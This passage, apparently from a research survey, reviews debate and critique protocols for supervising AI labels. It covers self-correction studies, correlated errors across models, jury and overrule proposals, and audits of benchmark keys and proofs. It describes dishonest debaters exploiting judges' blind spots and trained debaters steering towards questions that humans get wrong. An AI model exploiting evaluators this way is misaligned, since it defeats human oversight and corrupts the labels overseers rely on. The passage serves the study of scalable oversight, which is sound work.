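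This judge is right about 127 of the 128 numbers, or 99.2%, so a test on random numbers would probably not reveal the problem. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore argue that a debate must work on the worst claims a debater could find, not only on average ones. Most experiments measure average performance. In Carro and colleagues' own study, for example, the debaters defended statements the researchers had written, so they could not search for the judge's weak points.

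### The conditional view

One reply is that critique works only when the critic knows something the evaluator doesn't and the evaluator checks the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues' results fit this view, since debate helped in only some of their model pairings. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Irving and Askell suggested in 2019 that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

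The conditions can be put as a formula. The net share of labels that critique corrects is

*e* · *s* · *a* − (1 − *e*) · *f* · *b*,

where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong and *s* is the share of those for which the critic states the real flaw. The evaluator accepts a share *a* of these sound critiques. The critic also raises false alarms on a share *f* of the right labels, and the evaluator accepts a share *b* of those.

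Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong. A critic finds the flaw in half of the wrong labels and raises false alarms on 20% of the right ones. If the evaluator accepts 80% of the sound critiques, four labels get corrected. An evaluator who checks carefully and accepts only 10% of the false alarms will change about two right labels to wrong ones, for a net gain of about two. With the same critic, an evaluator who can't tell false alarms from sound critiques, and accepts 80% of both, will change about 14 right labels to wrong ones and leave the labels worse than before.

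The two conditions in the conditional view may conflict, because the more the critic knows that the evaluator doesn't, the harder its claims may be to check. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list this limit on what non-experts can verify as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large. A large gap matters less when a flaw comes with something simple to check, as it often does in code and mathematics. The conditional view therefore supports critique in those fields, but leaves open how much critique can help with the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

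### Letting the critic overrule some answers

Another reply is to stop treating the evaluator's judgment as final. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute proposed letting the critic overrule the human on a small share of questions.

In principle, a hard question could be answered by splitting it into a huge number of simple ones, asking a human every one of them, and combining the answers. That would take far too much work, so debate puts only a few of the simple questions to the human. Asking the human a question more than once corrects random slips in such a procedure, but not systematic errors.

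The proposal deals with systematic errors as follows.

1. Assume that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution. Nobody needs to know which ones.
2. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false.
3. Bob chooses a rule that rejects some questions. It may reject at most a fraction ε of the distribution, which anyone can check by drawing questions at random.
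4. When the debate puts a rejected question to the human, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.
5. Alice wins only if her argument survives these changes.

If the assumption is true, Bob could choose a rule that rejects exactly the questions the human gets wrong, and correct those answers. Alice therefore can't rely on the human's mistakes, at least if Bob plays perfectly.

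Suppose ε is 1% and the distribution consists of the numbers from 0 to 127, all equally likely. Bob can then reject one number. The judge who believes that 91 is prime counts 32 primes, so without the new rule Alice could win with the false claim that there are at least 32. With the rule, Bob rejects 91 and answers that it isn't prime, so the count falls to 31 and Alice loses. Bob doesn't have to know that the judge is wrong about 91, because rejecting any other number that the judge calls prime would also reduce the count to 31.

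The drawback is that Bob can overrule correct answers too. If the judge makes no mistakes and counts 31 primes, Alice should be able to prove that there are at least 31. But Bob can overrule the correct answer that 97 is prime, so she can prove only that there are at least 30. An argument succeeds only if it holds whichever 1% of the answers Bob overrules, so a long chain of reasoning in which every step has to be right will often fail even when its conclusion is true.

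A rule that covers every possible question would be too large to write down. The institute suggested having a copy of Bob, frozen before the debate, decide which questions Bob rejects. Resetting the copy after every question keeps its decisions consistent. Bob would have to think through a great deal in advance, and the institute had no full solution to that.

It is also unclear how to choose ε, since for many questions nobody has a correct answer to check the human's against. Developers could have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions and see how often the ordinary answers were wrong. They could also raise ε until Alice can no longer prove anything useful, and then lower it a little, but this would fit ε to the work developers want done rather than to how often people are wrong.

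The institute itself raised the most serious objection, which is that the result depends on which distribution of questions the 1% refers to. Debaters trained to win may steer towards the questions that humans get wrong. Suppose that most debates about primes end at 51, 57, 87 or 91, which people easily mistake for primes, and that each comes up equally often. The judge would then be wrong about most of the questions that debates put to them, so the 1% assumption would be false. Each of the four numbers would also make up about a quarter of the questions, so Bob could not reject even one of them with his 1%.

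Counting the 1% over ordinary questions creates a different problem. If the distribution is the numbers from 0 to 12,799, Bob can reject 128 of them, enough to overrule every answer about the numbers below 128. Alice then couldn't prove that any number in that range is prime, so the rule would block true claims as well as false ones. As it stands, the proposal shows what protection against confident errors would require more than it provides that protection.

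*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol that makes the critic's job easier. In Irving and colleagues' original proof, Bob has to work out which of Alice's smaller claims is wrong, and this can take far more computing power than Alice needed to produce them. In the new protocol, Bob only needs to understand the argument well enough to pick out smaller claims that the result strongly depends on. This would help a critic that can't see the error. It does less for a human evaluator with false beliefs, who still answers the questions that Bob picks.

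### The argument for juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose a simpler change, replacing the single judge with a jury. If jurors are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, a majority is wrong about 10% of the time with three jurors and about 3% with seven. A jury should also be harder to hack, because a dishonest debater has to fool most of the jurors with the same argument. Appealing to one juror's false intuition that 91 is prime won't work if the others know that it is 7 × 13.

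This depends on the jurors making different mistakes. Suppose each juror is still wrong 20% of the time, but 15 of those 20 percentage points come from questions that every juror gets wrong. A jury of seven would then be wrong about 15% of the time, and adding more jurors would not lower that rate. Training would make this worse, because it would reward debaters for finding the questions that the jurors all get wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata recognise that a jury does not correct biases its members share, so they recommend diverse juries.

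Diversity may be hard to get from AI models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer as a cheaper judge on 82 of that judge's 83 confident errors. In Carro and colleagues' first tests, voting worked better for people than for models. Juries therefore seem most promising against errors that come from one evaluator's particular beliefs, and least promising against the widely shared errors that the selection argument predicts.

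### Where the positions part

Supporters and sceptics mostly agree on the logic. Their expectations differ on four questions of fact.

1. Does the critic see errors that the evaluator misses? Supporters expect that looking for one flaw will often turn up what reading the whole answer did not. Sceptics expect shared blind spots, particularly when both are similar models.
2. Does a confident evaluator change the verdict after a correct critique? Supporters think a concrete flaw is hard to ignore, while sceptics expect the evaluator's existing belief to win too often.
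3. Can the evaluator tell a sound critique from an unsound one? If not, a persuasive critic will spoil right labels along with correcting wrong ones.
4. Does the benefit last when developers train models against the critic? Supporters hope that the models will make fewer errors of every kind, and sceptics expect them to keep the errors that neither the critic nor the evaluator can see.

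## Whether the critic can see the error

### A model reviewing its own answer

The simplest choice of critic is the model that gave the answer. In 2023, many researchers hoped that a model could improve its answers just by rereading them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on the models of the time in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Each model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer, and answered again with its own comments in view. It reviewed and revised its answer up to twice, and nobody told it whether the first answer was right.

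GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after it reviewed its answers twice. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point there, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong options in that test look plausible, so asking the model to look for problems may have pushed it towards one of them.

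Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Right answers never went back for review, so the model couldn't change them to wrong ones. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense test rose to 89.7%. Random guessing would have raised it to about 88%. Each question has five options, so a model that knows its choice is wrong and tries two of the other four at random will find the right one half the time.

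Another reported gain, on a writing task with set requirements, arose because the review prompt described the requirements more fully than the original prompt. When the model was given the full instructions from the start, it scored 81.8%, and reviewing its work lowered the score to 75.1%.

Using several copies of the model didn't make critique more effective than a simple vote. Three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's mathematics over two rounds, producing nine answers per question, and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote over nine separate answers, with no critique, reached 88.2%.

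Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed work published up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks with only a prompt to do so. The main exceptions were tasks whose answers split into parts that the model can check one by one, such as a question that asks for a list. They traced the failures mostly to the step of finding errors. A critic of labels has an easier job because it doesn't need to supply the right answer, but it still has to find the errors.

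### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

A model may overlook its own error because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has that knowledge and fails to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. In the paper's simplest example, a model corrected a user's claim that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply already contained that claim, it ended the reply without correcting it.

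Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − *A*(own) / *A*(user),

where *A*(own) is how often the model reaches the right answer after an error in its own reply, and *A*(user) is how often it does so after the same error in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. That is close to the average of 64.5% that Tsui found across 14 open models that answer without reasoning at length first. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

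Much of the blind spot seems to come from training data. The example conversations used to train such models almost never show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, and training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut it by 76.0%. Reasoning models, which learn from long texts full of second thoughts, had a small or negative blind spot. Since many evaluators are now reasoning models, the blind spot may matter much less than it did.

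However, Tsui planted these errors, and a model may easily recognise a mistake that it would never have made. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, though they may have had the knowledge to catch more. If these figures are a fair guide, a developer who asks an evaluator to check its own labels, presented as another evaluator's, would find at most about one error in nine.

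### Right answers abandoned after criticism

Asking a model to reconsider its answers can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models answer science questions and then sent them a short reaction that contained no information about the correct answer. On biology questions, Qwen3-max then corrected 4.65% of its answers and changed 6.98% from right to wrong. These percentages would be consistent with 8 corrections and 12 new errors on a test of 172 questions. In chemistry and earth science, corrections slightly outnumbered new errors. Across all three subjects, the figures imply 16 of each, which would leave the model's overall accuracy unchanged.

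Xu and colleagues then trained smaller Qwen models to respond better to such reactions. A model earned 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one. It lost 1 point for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for keeping a wrong one. Before training, the larger of the two models changed 2.8% of its answers from wrong to right after a reaction and 2.7% from right to wrong. After training, those figures were 8.1% and 1.7%. Its first answers had hardly improved, so the gain came from its revisions. Training that rewarded only the final answer produced almost no gain, because the model abandoned more right answers as well as correcting more wrong ones.

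This is better evidence for self-critique than anything Huang and colleagues found, since the model improved without new information. But it comes from multiple-choice questions with known answers, and the trained model did not correct about 85% of its wrong answers.

### Test results and other outside feedback

Kamoi and colleagues found that models often correct themselves when they get reliable external feedback, for example from running code, a proof checker, or a web search. Suppose a model has judged the /safedir code safe. Rereading the code may leave the model just as confident. But if a test requests /safedir-old/passwords.txt and the function opens the file, that result contradicts the model's verdict, and the model only has to work out why. Someone has to think of testing that path first, though, and a test suite written by the same model may omit exactly the case it overlooked.

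Kamoi and colleagues also warn that some studies let the model use a search engine only when it reviewed its answer. If the model would have answered correctly with the search engine from the start, the review added nothing. For the same reason, a developer checking labels should compare a critic that has tools with an evaluator that has the same tools.

Bad feedback can be worse than none. In an experiment by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a model wrote texts that had to satisfy certain constraints, and its first drafts satisfied 84% of them. The researchers then had it revise each draft in one of three ways:

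| What the model received before revising | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|
| An exact list of the constraints it had failed | 90% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
| Comments from a model judge that had not seen the task | 70% |

The comments did nearly as much damage when the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints as when the whole task was hidden. Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but the constraints can easily be missing if they are in a system prompt. A plain request to revise helped here, unlike in Huang and colleagues' experiments, probably because a model can check constraints one at a time.

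### Critics from other models

A critic may share the evaluator's mistakes even if it comes from another developer and has different weights and at least partly different training. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined shared errors among more than 350 models, mainly using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so chance would have produced 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

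The more accurate two models were, the more of their errors they shared. Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the HELM data predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, rising to about 74% if each were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while accuracy mattered less. Using models from different companies therefore makes some difference, but a developer who pairs the two best models available may find that they make similar errors.

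Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues' measure adjusts for each model's accuracy and uses the probabilities the model gives to all the options, so the finding does not depend on one way of measuring similarity.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it matched its own. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A critic that works this way will miss the errors it shares with the evaluator, even if it finds many others.

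Faulty answer keys probably explain part of the agreement. If the key to a question is wrong, good models will tend to give the same right answer, and a leaderboard will count that as a shared error. This could make accurate models look more alike than they are. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain the whole effect, since nearly every pair of models, including many weak ones, agreed more often than chance.

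Models that check work can share blind spots too. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check comments meant to help pupils fix their Python programs. Experts had labelled each comment valid or invalid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote caught 19.2%. If each model had independently caught a quarter of the invalid comments, at least half of the models would have agreed on only about 4% of them. So the models mostly caught and missed the same invalid comments.

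The panel did better when any four of its members could reject a comment, catching 30.9% of the invalid comments while accepting 95.5% of the valid ones. The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. All of these models are now old, but the comparison still suggests that a strong critic can be more useful than a large panel if the developer can tolerate its false alarms.

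Small models show the same pattern even when they are given the correct answer. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 16 small models a question, its reference answer and a student's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time. If three judges of about that quality made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time, but juries of three added only 0.06 percentage points. Letting the judges criticise one another's verdicts lowered accuracy in every arrangement tested.

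### How often the evaluator and the critic miss the same error

A critic's usefulness depends on how often it catches the errors that the evaluator has missed, which can be very different from how often it catches errors in general. Let *a* be the share of errors that the evaluator misses, *b* the share that the critic misses, and φ the correlation between the two kinds of miss. The share that both miss is

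*ab* + φ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose the evaluator and the critic each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent (φ = 0), they both miss the same 1% of all errors (0.1 × 0.1), so the critic catches 90% of what the evaluator missed. If their misses are correlated with φ = 0.6, they both miss the same 6.4% (0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09), and the critic catches only 36% of what the evaluator missed.

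| Correlation | Errors missed by both, out of 1,000 | Errors the critic catches, out of the 100 the evaluator missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 63 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 9 |

The critic catches 90% of all errors in every row, so a developer who tested it by itself would see no difference between the rows. To estimate its value as a second reader, the developer has to test it on errors the evaluator missed.

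Reducing the correlation between the critic's misses and the evaluator's can help more than lowering the critic's miss rate. If the correlation stays at 0.6 and the critic's miss rate falls from 10% to 5%, the critic would catch about 56 of 100 errors the evaluator missed. If the miss rate stays at 10% and the correlation falls to 0.3, it would catch 63.

The 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong on the same question, so it shouldn't be used as φ. Suppose the evaluator and the critic each get 10% of questions wrong, independently of each other, and choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. Out of 100 errors by the evaluator, the critic would also be wrong on about 10 and would give the same wrong answer on about 6. It would disagree with the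 evaluator on the other 94. If φ were 0.6 instead, the critic would be wrong on 64 of the 100.

### Why confident errors are harder for a second model

A critic that seems fairly independent on average may still share the errors that the evaluator is sure about. In Li and colleagues' study, a very cheap judge called JEV gave its verdict a probability of 1 on 2,332 items. JEV and GPT-6 were each right on 97.8% of these items, and they were right or wrong together on all but 2. JEV made about 51 errors here, so GPT-6 would have disagreed with at most 2 of them.

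The two judges' errors were much less correlated where JEV was unsure. On the 214 items where it gave its verdict a probability below 0.6, JEV made 96 errors, and GPT-6 was right on 63 of those. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.08, compared with about 0.98 on the items where JEV was certain.

This weakens the case for attacking every label. A system that asks for help when it is unsure would have sent the doubtful verdicts to GPT-6 anyway, and on this evidence GPT-6 would have found almost none of the errors among the confident ones. A likely explanation is that a judge becomes certain when nothing in an item points to another verdict, and that an item that misleads one model this way tends to mislead others.

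Errors that only one judge made were generally rare. Li and colleagues found that JEV missed 19 of the 3,741 items that at least 12 of 13 other judges got right, and GPT-6 missed 25. On the 311 items that at least 10 of the 13 got wrong, both JEV and GPT-6 scored 9.6%.

Bad labels could account for much of this. One of the researchers rechecked 26 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that asks whether a document supports an answer, on which both judges had disagreed with the benchmark. In 24 of them, the evidence did not support the benchmark's label. If bad labels explain the same share of the errors made with full confidence, only about four of those errors would be real, too few to estimate how often GPT-6 would catch one. GPT-6 was also judging with little time to reason, and nobody had told it to look for a flaw. A critic with more time and clearer instructions might do better.

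The jury of three language models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* repeated almost all the confident errors of a cheap judge, again JEV. The material included essays and dialogues, and human ratings were the standard. On 84 of JEV's most confident errors, the models individually gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Giving the models more time to reason, or replacing them with more expensive ones, hardly changed this. For a second judge, Perplexity's Decider, the models repeated the wrong verdict 86.5% of the time, compared with 47.9% if errors had been independent.

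Here too, some of the supposed errors may not be errors. Of the 84 items, 72 had several raters, who disagreed on 62 of them. A model's verdict that departs from the average rating on such an item may be a reasonable minority view. But the models also repeated JEV's verdict on some items where all the raters agreed. Both studies therefore suggest that confident errors are more widely shared than other errors, though neither gives a reliable estimate of the difference.

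### When neither has seen the source

The evaluator and the critic both miss some errors because neither has the information that would reveal them. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A model judge evaluated this reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong with it. When the researchers added the passages, the same judge found that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

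Using a more capable judge did not make up for a missing source. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, on a benchmark of factual claims. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty claims it flagged and the share of sound claims it passed, so guessing would score 50%. The three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it.

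A critic that lacks information therefore needs a different remedy from one that lacks ability. If a critic has the source but can't follow the argument, a stronger model may help, or one trained on different material. If the critic lacks the source, a different model will probably miss the error too, unless it already knows the fact.

Suppose an evaluator has missed 100 errors, 60 of which are visible only in a document it never saw. A critic that also lacks the document and catches 90% of the other 40 will find 36. A correlation of 0.6 gave the same result above, but here the two models may share nothing except the missing document. If the critic had the document, it could find up to 90.

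However, more text does not always help a judge. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full source, while mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents lowered performance by 2 to 5 percentage points. A good reference summary of a news article did not work as well as the article itself. Giving the judge both removed most of the improvement in precision from the article alone, perhaps because the judge treated acceptable differences from the summary as errors.

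These details are less secure than the main result. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before running the experiments and tested 81 of them, but only 32 met the standard they had set. However, they found that showing the source helped with all three judges, as one would expect, since a judge can't compare an answer with a passage it doesn't have.

### What a fresh session or a different model adds

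A developer who can't supply more information can still change how the review is done. The simplest step is to have the same model review the work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song suggested that this would help because the text would no longer look like the model's own output. The blind spot Tsui measured makes this explanation plausible, but Song did not test it directly.

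Song (2026) returned to the question in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean. Each contained five planted errors. Song scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its complaints that matched a planted error. Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new session, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%.

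GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, which was not significantly better than Claude in a new session, but the two models found partly different errors. In the main comparison, one Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors. Adding a second Claude review raised the total to 64, while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85.

In its own review, GPT-5.4 found 64 of the 150 errors, including 29 that Claude had missed. If it had been equally likely to find the errors Claude missed and the ones Claude found, it would have found about 40 of the ones Claude missed. The lower count implies a correlation of about 0.3 between the two models' misses. There were 65 errors that neither model found.

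It isn't clear how much of the gain came from GPT-5.4 being a different model and how much from its being a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and one review by each model found 82, but the difference was not significant. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 24.0%, below Claude's review of its own work. A developer who switches models to get a more independent review may therefore get a worse one if the new model is less capable.

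The best choice also varied with the material. Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% to 37.2%) but much lower on tutorials (24.5% to 42.1%). On tutorials, all six arrangements with an outside model did better than all four that used only Claude. Both models found only about one in five missing features.

Giving the reviewer the original request as well as the finished work did not clearly help. GPT-5.4's score hardly changed, and the two Gemini models did slightly worse with the request. This doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues' results. A reviewer could probably find many of Song's planted errors by reading the work alone, while the faults in Kumar and colleagues' examples could be found only by comparing the work with the source.

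Song's study is small, and its main comparison has several weaknesses that Song sets out in detail:

- Claude's three reviews of the full set found 56, 37 and 29 errors. The comparison starts from the best of them, so the second Claude review may have added little partly because it was a weaker review.
- The records of Claude's reviews don't contain the model's original output, so nobody can check them against it.
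- A program decided whether a complaint matched a planted error, partly by comparing words with a Korean description. Most of Claude's reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have received too little credit.
- GPT-5.4 could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of its comments mentions the list of planted errors.

The program could also accept a complaint that pointed to the right line for the wrong reason. Tests of critics often have this weakness, and *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides a collection of problems to address it. Experts checked long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, and recorded the errors in the flawed ones. A model gets one score for recognising that a solution is flawed and another for naming the error the expert found. Some of the programming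 problems include a correct verdict that a program is wrong, supported by an incorrect account of which part is faulty. A critic that accepts this account would do well on a test that counts only verdicts, even though it has not seen the error.

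## Errors found in work that experts had approved

Critics have found errors in benchmark answer keys, mathematical papers and working software that qualified people had already accepted. Unlike the planted errors in Song's study, these are mistakes that people made and missed in their work. Nobody has a full list of them, so an audit can't count the errors that both the critic and the experts missed.

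### The answer key to Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. A mistake in its answer key recurs every time someone runs the test.

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), specialists submitted each question with an answer and a written solution. Reviewers with graduate degrees commented on these, and the organisers then made the final selection with further reviewers. Reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if this would take more than five minutes, so the confidence behind many answers was mainly that of the specialist who wrote them. The organisers also offered rewards for reporting errors and, according to Scale AI, removed the errors found this way before finalising the set in April 2025.

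The makers' selection method probably increased the share of questions with wrong answer keys. They generally kept only questions that leading models had failed, and a model that answers correctly is still marked wrong if the key is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, unless a model happens to match a wrong key. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

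In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used AI analysis and human reviewers to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It judged about 29% of the answers to be incorrect or misleading based on published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

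The makers responded by having several experts review biology, chemistry and health questions. Phan and colleagues put the rate of disagreement with the key at about 18%. When they counted every question on which even one expert dissented, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that supported the key but that the others had overlooked. Some questions also draw on their writers' laboratory experience, which the literature may not confirm. On these figures, more than a quarter of the questions that a single expert would have flagged were no longer flagged after wider review. The makers had an interest in defending their key, but even by their lower figure, experts disputed nearly one in five answers.

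A later audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole benchmark. A team at the Chinese company Alibaba had outside experts judge each question, answer and solution separately. Several models also attempted every question eight times, and the company's own experts made the final decisions. They passed 668 of the 2,500 items unchanged. For flawed items that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the company's experts settled on final versions of 1,143. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or because checking them needed knowledge the team didn't have.

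Not all of the 1,143 revised items had wrong answers, since questions were also revised for being ambiguous or leaving out an assumption. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on HLE-Verified than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the question or answer had been wrong. This suggests that the old key often marked right answers as wrong. The higher scores aren't independent confirmation, though, because the experts could see the models' answers when they decided which items were sound.

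HLE's makers have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes it among the tests used to rank leading models.

### Proofs and published papers

Experts can usually settle whether an alleged error in a mathematical proof is real. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system that referees papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven AI-generated preprints released by OpenAI, all of which claimed progress on central problems in mathematics. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the papers' main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify may also have raised many false alarms, so readers can't judge from these results how far to trust any one of its complaints.

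In another case the errors were more serious, though models rather than people had approved the work. The mathematician Q. Tang used OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of a 2022 conjecture and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to review it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong in three more reviews, but OSVerify found a second error that broke the proof again. Since OSVerify also runs on frontier models, its advantage may have come more from how it organises the checking than from knowledge the other reviewers lacked.

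Criticism of accepted proofs can also be mistaken. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an early review that reported a serious slip in one proof, which seemed to use a probability of success where it needed a probability of failure. The typeset paper had a bar over one symbol to mark the event as a failure, but the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar. An evaluator who read the same extracted text would probably have upheld the criticism. The auditors withdrew it after looking at the original, and they confirmed no substantive error in any of the main results. However, a reviewer could not regard the analysis in one chapter as fully checked, so the absence of a confirmed error there is only weak evidence that the proof is right.

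A formal check makes some false alarms less likely. The AI agents in *KAPPA* (2026) examine statistics papers and test their own findings in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. *KAPPA* tested the agents on three papers with published corrections. The agents found every published error, traced it to the step that the correction named, and raised no false alarms. In one paper they gave a counterexample to a false statement, and in the other two they found gaps in the proofs of true theorems.

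This was easier than auditing a paper with no known errors. For at least one paper, the developers limited the check to a few results that included the faulty ones. The agents' records never mention the corrections, but the corrections could have been in the underlying models' training data.

In *Representations of p-adic reductive groups*, Renard (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and then Anthropic's Claude proofread Renard's own mathematics monograph, which was already in print. Readers had reported many errors since the first edition, and the second AI review led Renard to correct some further mathematical errors. Renard calls one of the original proofs "completely wrong" and has replaced it with one that Gemini wrote. Renard, the specialist who decided what to change, finds the new proof entirely convincing, but it may also need adversarial critique.

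*To Err Is Human* (2025) extends this kind of search to papers accepted by two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. GPT-5 first looks for objective mistakes, such as a miscalculation or a logical contradiction. A second GPT-5 reviewer then rechecks each report and removes those it considers false alarms. Typos and wrong cross-references that don't affect the main results don't count as substantive. The second pass should catch careless reports, but both reviewers may misread a passage in the same way. Experts therefore need to check a sample of the surviving reports before anyone treats the total as a count of real errors.

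### How many errors reviewers miss

Experiments with planted errors can measure what reviewers miss, because the researchers know how many errors there are. The best-known study of human reviewers is by Schroter and colleagues (2008). They added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of medical trials and asked 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to take part. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that they found an average of 2.58 to 3 of the nine major errors, or about 30%, and *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* gives an average of 2.6.

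Training peer reviewers doesn't seem to improve their reviews much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials, including one at the *BMJ*, with 616 reviewers in total, and found that training had no effect on review quality. The trials' results varied a good deal, so some kinds of training may still work.

AI reviewers have often found a larger share of planted errors than human reviewers have. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test by Liu and Shah in which models found the single planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers. The best system in Litvak's test found a larger share. These results don't establish that AI reviewers are better than human ones, because the tests used different papers and errors. It is also unclear how closely planted errors resemble the ones authors make.

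With real errors, researchers have to estimate the total. One standard method is to have two critics search the same work separately. If the first finds *A* errors, the second finds *B*, and *C* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*A* × *B* / *C*.

The reasoning is that an independent second critic should find the same share of the first critic's errors as of all the errors.

Song's experiment shows how misleading this can be. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, of which 35 were the same. The formula gives a total of about 102, and the two models had found 85 between them, so a developer would conclude that about 17 were left. In fact 65 were left, because the models tended to miss the same errors. When two critics of an answer key report mostly the same faults, they may have found nearly everything or they may both be missing the same faults, and a developer can't tell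 which from the overlap alone.

### Code review in production

Companies run AI critics on code at a much larger scale. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was checking more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Unlike an audit, most of this review happens before a colleague has approved the change, when only its author has judged it ready.

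Other studies give very different rates. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at the home-appliance maker Beko marked most of an AI reviewer's comments as resolved. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined 5,652 comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that programmers ignored most comments from four AI reviewers.

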